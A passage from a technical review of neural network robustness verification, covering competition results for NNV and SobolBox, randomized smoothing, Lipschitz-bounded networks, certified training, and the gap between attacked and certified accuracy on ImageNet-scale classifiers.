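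All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the samples, but an attacker need not choose inputs that way. Randomized smoothing also uses sampling, but it replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one and certifies a radius within which no perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

### NNV's verdicts on CIFAR-100

In the 2025 verification competition, NNV reported such estimates as proofs. On the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, it reported that 190 specifications hold. α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples for 29. The results that Kaulen and colleagues list for each query show that NNV reported 19 of those 29 specifications as holding.

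| α,β-CROWN's result | Queries | NNV reported "holds" | NNV gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Counterexample | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Undecided | 71 | 71 | 0 |

NNV reported "holds" for every specification except ten. CORA found counterexamples for exactly those ten, each in about 15 seconds, so failures may be common enough in these cases for sampling to find them. NNV reported "holds" for about two thirds of the 29 specifications with a reported counterexample.

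Kaulen and colleagues do not state which method NNV used on these queries, but the running times strongly suggest conformal inference. NNV took between 74.7 and 79.6 seconds on every query it answered, whether α,β-CROWN took 10 seconds or ran out of time. Such constant times would come from drawing a fixed number of samples rather than from a search. NNV also proved nothing on Tiny ImageNet, whose network has a similar design, so it would be surprising if its star sets had proved almost everything on CIFAR-100.

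Whether these 19 verdicts count as errors depends on the scoring rule. The organisers published results under two rules. Under the exact rule, a counterexample had to break the specification when they ran it on their own machine. The other rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

| | Exact rule | Small tolerance |
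|---|---|---|
| NNV's accepted "holds" verdicts on CIFAR-100 | 190 | 171 |
| Penalties on CIFAR-100 | 0 | 19 |
| Points on CIFAR-100 | 1,900 | −1,140 |
| Overall place | 5th | 6th |

Under the exact rule, NNV came first on CIFAR-100, ahead of α,β-CROWN, even though the organisers also gave α,β-CROWN points for all 29 counterexamples. The organisers therefore gave points for contradictory answers to the same 19 queries.

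The rule with a tolerance is more credible here. The benchmark's designers kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to expose unsound tools. Results from SoundnessBench also support this rule. In 2025 all its specifications were false by design, yet under the exact rule NeuralSAT received credit for 12 proofs and CORA for 18. With the tolerance, the organisers penalised all 30.

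NNV's calculation may still have been correct. Each ball has 3,072 free values, and a specification with a counterexample can easily have a failure rate far below what sampling could detect. The mistake was to report that no failure exists when the calculation supported only the claim that the failure rate is probably very low. For the 71 queries that α,β-CROWN left undecided, NNV's verdict gives information about the failure rate but doesn't settle whether the specification holds. The same caution applies to the competition's object-detection benchmark, where NNV reported "holds" for 71 of 72 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 61. Nobody found a counterexample there, so the organisers had no grounds for a penalty.

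### SobolBox and the number of inputs

SobolBox's results can be compared across networks with different numbers of inputs. After sampling and local optimisation, it reports "holds" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. This range may be too narrow but never too wide, because it includes only outputs that SobolBox has found. A sound verifier can err only by making the range too wide. The table gives SobolBox's results for five benchmarks in 2025. Where the two rules give different results, the exact rule's result is listed first.

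| Benchmark | Inputs | Accepted "holds" verdicts | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 118 | 43 | 1 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 795 or 413 | 215 | 21 or 403 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 2–100 | 0 | 10 | 33 |

SobolBox answered every query correctly on networks with two or four inputs. On networks with five, it made one mistake, on an ACAS Xu query for which five other tools found a counterexample. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries and found 647 of the specifications to be false. SobolBox gave 816 "holds" verdicts on these classifiers. If all its penalties there were for false "holds" verdicts, 403 of the 816, or about half, were wrong with the tolerance. Over the whole regular track, SobolBox had 55 penalties under the exact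 rule and 437 with the tolerance.

The 3-SAT benchmark is an extreme case. Its networks reject any input that is not exactly 0 or 1 in every position, so the counterexamples are isolated corners of the input box and have no volume. Half of the specifications are false, but the failure rate under uniform sampling is exactly zero, so random sampling would never find a counterexample. SobolBox found its ten counterexamples only because it also optimises.

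### The 2026 results

SobolBox's penalties fell to two in the 2026 regular track, but its accepted "holds" verdicts also fell, from 1,122 under the exact rule in 2025 to 204. Ladner and colleagues describe two changes that probably helped reduce the penalties: a wider search for counterexamples, and a separate mode for inputs restricted to 0 and 1 that never reports "holds". The benchmarks and scoring rules also changed, so the two years are not directly comparable. SobolBox still could not handle VGG-16 or VGG-19 when every input value could vary, because its method of spreading sample points supports at most 21,201 inputs.

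NNV had no penalties in 2026, with 1,028 accepted "holds" verdicts and 963 counterexamples, up from 354 in the 2025 regular track. Its Python successor, n2v, also had no penalties, with 632 accepted "holds" verdicts and 1,045 counterexamples. Both tools still offer conformal inference, but the totals don't separate its probabilistic verdicts from proofs. The lack of penalties doesn't show that the "holds" verdicts are proofs, because finding more counterexamples first would leave fewer false specifications for the probabilistic mode to accept.

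The VGG-16 results also give a reason to check counterexamples. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, nnenum, PyRAT and NNV each received credit for one counterexample among the 18 queries, under both scoring rules. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Either the queries changed, or the counterexample relied on an input tolerance that the organisers have since abolished. Checking whether every value in the 2025 counterexample lies exactly within the 2026 limits, and then running VGG-16 on it, would show which.

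## Certified robustness at ImageNet scale and the remaining gap

Robustness is much easier to guarantee if researchers can change the classifier for that purpose. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a classifier certifiable if a program can return, for any image, some radius around the image within which the classifier's answer cannot change. This radius may be far smaller than the largest one within which the answer stays the same, and the certified answer may be wrong.

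The methods that certify robustness best on ImageNet build or train a classifier for that purpose, so their certificates do not apply to the pretrained VGG-19.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a smoothed one. It makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the class that the base classifier outputs most often across them.

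Suppose the base classifier returns class c on noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is above 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then returns c for every image within an L2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

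The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose the most votes when the image moves. Let x′ be an image at distance d from x. The noisy copies of x and x′ follow two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, which differ only along the line from x to x′. Among all base classifiers with probability p around x, the worst one therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to that line and returns c only on the side away from x′. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics makes this step rigorous.) If the boundary is at distance t from x, then p = Φ(t/σ), so t = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Around x′, the probability of c is

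Φ((t − d)/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than t. Any other base classifier keeps at least as many votes for c, so c remains the majority answer.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes only one value can't leave this ball, because no value can change by more than 1. The ball also covers any change of 4/255 to about 5,500 values, or 3.7% of the photograph. But if all 150,528 values may change, the certificate guarantees only

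1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.0030, or 0.76/255,

for each value, which is less than one step of an ordinary digital image. This conversion is a standard way to get L∞ certificates, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits it with state-of-the-art results. Covering the customary 4/255 on all values would take an L2 radius of 6.09.

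Sampling also limits the radius, because p must be estimated. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies to compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For the bound to reach 0.99, about 9,930 copies must receive the same label. If all 10,000 do, the bound is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ, the largest this procedure can certify. At σ = 1, certifying an L2 radius of 6.09 would require about 12 billion copies, all with the same label.

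The 0.1% is the chance that sampling has overestimated p. Unless that happens, the certificate covers every image in the ball, whereas the sampling bounds discussed earlier always allow a small share of failures.

Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 4090 graphics card. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about eight days, and ImageNet networks are much larger.

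### What smoothing costs in accuracy

Ordinary classifiers do badly on images this noisy. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves a photograph by an L2 distance of about 194, which is 167 times the certified radius in the example. The leading methods therefore put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of the base classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier.

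Much of the accuracy is still lost. The large BEiT network that such methods use as a base classifier scores 88.6% on ImageNet by itself, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Sun and colleagues give these percentages of ImageNet photographs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated L2 radius:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
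|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen for each photograph | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zero in the first row comes from the sampling limit of 3.2σ, which is 1.6 when σ is 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by having a second smoothed network choose σ for each photograph. They proved that the certificate is valid as long as the choice stays the same throughout the ball, and formalized the proof in Lean. The final radius is the smaller of the radius for the class and the radius for the choice of σ. On ImageNet, the gain over a fixed σ is limited. A σ of 0.5 for every photograph gives better results up to a radius of 1.5, even though they fine-tuned the classifier only for the adaptive method.

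Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the highest recent figures in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. A denoiser never removes the noise perfectly, so they train the base classifier on the leftover errors that confuse it most. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier correctly classifies 79% of photographs without an attack. It has a certificate of at least 0.5 on 74%, 1.0 on 64% and 1.5 on 56%. They certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the 64% is compatible with a true figure from about 54% to 73%.

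### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A network has Lipschitz constant L if its list of scores never moves by more than L times the distance the image moves. CLEVER tried to estimate a local constant of this kind from samples. A designer can instead build the network so that L is known in advance. Brau and colleagues give the resulting L2 certificate for an image whose top class is c and whose runner-up is k:

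(F_c(x) − F_k(x)) / (√2 · L).

If the image moves by d, the scores move by at most L · d. The lead then shrinks by at most √2 · L · d, which happens when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. The certificate takes one run of the network to compute and holds with certainty, apart from rounding error.

Every ordinary network made of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling has a Lipschitz constant. The simplest way to bound it is to multiply the constants of the layers, but the resulting bound is usually too large to be useful. If each of 19 layers could double a distance, the bound L would be 524,288, and a lead of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.00001.

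Designers therefore use layers that can't increase distances. The best are orthogonal layers, which preserve L2 distances exactly. Interval bounds grow exponentially through such layers, as in the rotation example, but the Lipschitz bound stays 1 at any depth.

Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached two billion. After each training step, its method moves the matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices, approximating the move with a short series. The approximation errors accumulate, so once per epoch the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This correction matters for the certificate because if each of 100 matrices could stretch distances by 0.1%, the network's true Lipschitz constant could be 10.5% above the assumed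 value of 1.

Instead of convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. This design follows from a proof by Hu and colleagues that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

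On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. Within this radius, an attacker can change one color value by 36 steps out of 255, or 1,296 values by one step each. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Even the first version is 15 percentage points less accurate than VGG-19, although it has about 14 times as many parameters.

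Larger networks may narrow this difference. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper stopped helping after 64 layers. Transformers have driven much of the recent progress in other image classifiers, but they are hard to use here because, as Brau and colleagues point out, standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

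At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet photographs as LipNeXt, even in the smoothing study with the lower result (52.4%) of the two. But LipNeXt's certificates don't depend on sampling, and each takes one run instead of 10,000.

### Certified training

A third approach keeps an ordinary ReLU network but trains it so that a verifier can prove it robust. This is the usual choice for L∞ balls. The ideal training loss would be the worst loss anywhere in the ball, which is as hard to compute as verification itself. An attack gives a value that is too low, and interval bounds give one that is too high. Recent methods combine the two, for example as

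(1 − α) · (loss on an adversarial image) + α · (loss on the interval bounds).

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, training on interval bounds alone gave a network with only 26.77% accuracy and 19.82% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255. Tighter bounds tend to give worse results in training because they make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

Two 2026 papers improve the combination with a teacher, a network of the same design trained only on adversarial images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the new network to match the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities.

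On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT reaches 40.06% accuracy and 28.19% certified accuracy, while its teacher network reaches 46.78% accuracy. The drop in accuracy from teacher to certifiable network is larger on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, where De Palma's teacher network reaches 40.30% and the certifiable network reaches 28.17%.

All these networks have only seven layers. Each image has 12,288 values, about a twelfth as many as VGG-19's input. De Palma still left out some of the reduced-ImageNet experiments because they took too much computation. The 2026 competition benchmark on certified training shows that current verifiers don't finish some queries even on networks of this kind.

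Changing a network after training would make it possible to start from VGG-19's pretrained weights. The method of Baninajjar and colleagues does this by setting as many weights as possible to zero. It also worked on small networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, for which a verifier could then prove up to 24 and 34 times as many specifications, respectively. But the method solves a linear program for each layer, with every weight in the layer as a variable, which would mean more than 100 million variables for VGG-19's first fully connected layer.

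### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have no counterexample within that radius. Every certified image counts towards it, and no image that an attack breaks does. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, provided both are measured for the same network, radius and images.

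The table gives recent results in percent. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack. Where the table has no attack figure, clean accuracy serves as the upper limit.

| Images and radius | Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Robust accuracy lies in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, L2 1.0 | Smoothed (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79 | – | 64 | 64–79 |
| ImageNet, L2 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0 | – | 22.4 | 22.4–41.0 |
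| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0 | – | 41.2 | 41.2–57.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5 | – | 35.0 | 35.0–45.5 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, L∞ 1/255 | De Palma | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 | 14.12–18.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet, L∞ 1/255 | De Palma | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 | 27.61–32.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet, L∞ 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 28.19–31.14 |

For the L∞ networks, the remaining gap is 3 to 5 percentage points. For AD-CERT, about 3 images in 100 survived AutoAttack but have no proof of robustness. A stronger attack could break each of these, or a longer verifier run could prove it robust. The ranges for the L2 classifiers are wider partly because clean accuracy is a weak upper limit, so their width is a poor measure of how loose the certificates are.

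The gap also depends on how much weight training gives to the bounds. Melis and colleagues varied this weight, α, from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Reducing the gap beyond a certain point therefore means accepting a less accurate network. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap, which is why *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy together with clean accuracy.

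Without certified training, the teacher networks have a wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. AD-CERT's teacher keeps 33.16% accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny ImageNet, slightly more than AD-CERT itself. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at roughly zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first 10 images in 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to support that estimate, because even if α,β-CROWN could verify 25% of all images, it would verify none in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. De Palma tested a similar teacher on 500 images and could certify 17.4%.

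So it is unclear whether the teacher or AD-CERT is more robust. AD-CERT is robust on at least 28.19% of the images, while the teacher's figure could be higher or much lower. Certified training has made robustness easier to prove, but these figures don't show that it has increased robustness.

De Palma's results also show why both limits must come from the same images. The network trained with certified training has 32.6% certified accuracy on the first 500 Tiny ImageNet test images and 32.30% accuracy under attack on the full test set. Using these two figures would put the lower limit above the upper one. The first 500 images are easier than average, since certified accuracy on the full set is about 27.6%.

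Comparing results across different norms is just as misleading. On Tiny ImageNet, LipNeXt's 35.0% is for an L2 ball of radius 36/255 and AD-CERT's 28.19% is for an L∞ ball of radius 1/255, and neither ball contains the other. The L2 ball allows a single value to change by 36/255, which is outside the L∞ ball. The L∞ ball allows all 12,288 values to change by 1/255 at once, an L2 distance of about 111/255, which is outside the L2 ball.

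A fair comparison has to use an L2 radius large enough to contain the L∞ ball. LipNeXt certifies 18.0% of Tiny ImageNet at an L2 radius of 108/255, which covers every L∞ change up to 0.97/255. AD-CERT does much better by that measure, as expected, because Hu and colleagues didn't train LipNeXt for L∞ balls. SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for L∞, certifies 18.18% at 1/255, with a clean accuracy of only 25.69%.

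### The gap for an ordinary VGG-19

For an ordinarily trained VGG network at the customary L∞ radius of 4/255, the gap is close to zero because attacks succeed on almost every image. In the PGD results given earlier, one VGG-family network had a robust accuracy between 0 and 0.7% at a radius of 0.01, and it can't be higher at the larger radius of 4/255. A perfect verifier with unlimited time would therefore prove that network robust on at most 7 photographs in 1,000.

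The evidence for VGG-19 is less direct, because the attack on it had a looser limit. But VGG-16 and the other VGG network lost nearly all their accuracy under PGD, and VGG-19 is unlikely to be an exception, since it only adds three convolutional layers of the same kind to VGG-16.

A better verifier could still make a difference for some photographs, though the average does not show this. On the attack-resistant images mentioned earlier, the VGG network's robust accuracy at a radius of 0.01 could be anywhere from 0 to 54.1%.

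A gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is also possible at much smaller radii. As the radius shrinks from 0.01 to zero, accuracy under attack must rise from nearly zero to about 72%, and somewhere in that range many photographs withstand the attack but have no proof of robustness. Measuring the gap would require running an attack and a verifier on the same photographs. α,β-CROWN needed roughly 1,100 seconds for each of the largest VGG-16 queries, and at that rate 1,000 photographs would take about 13 days on one GPU.
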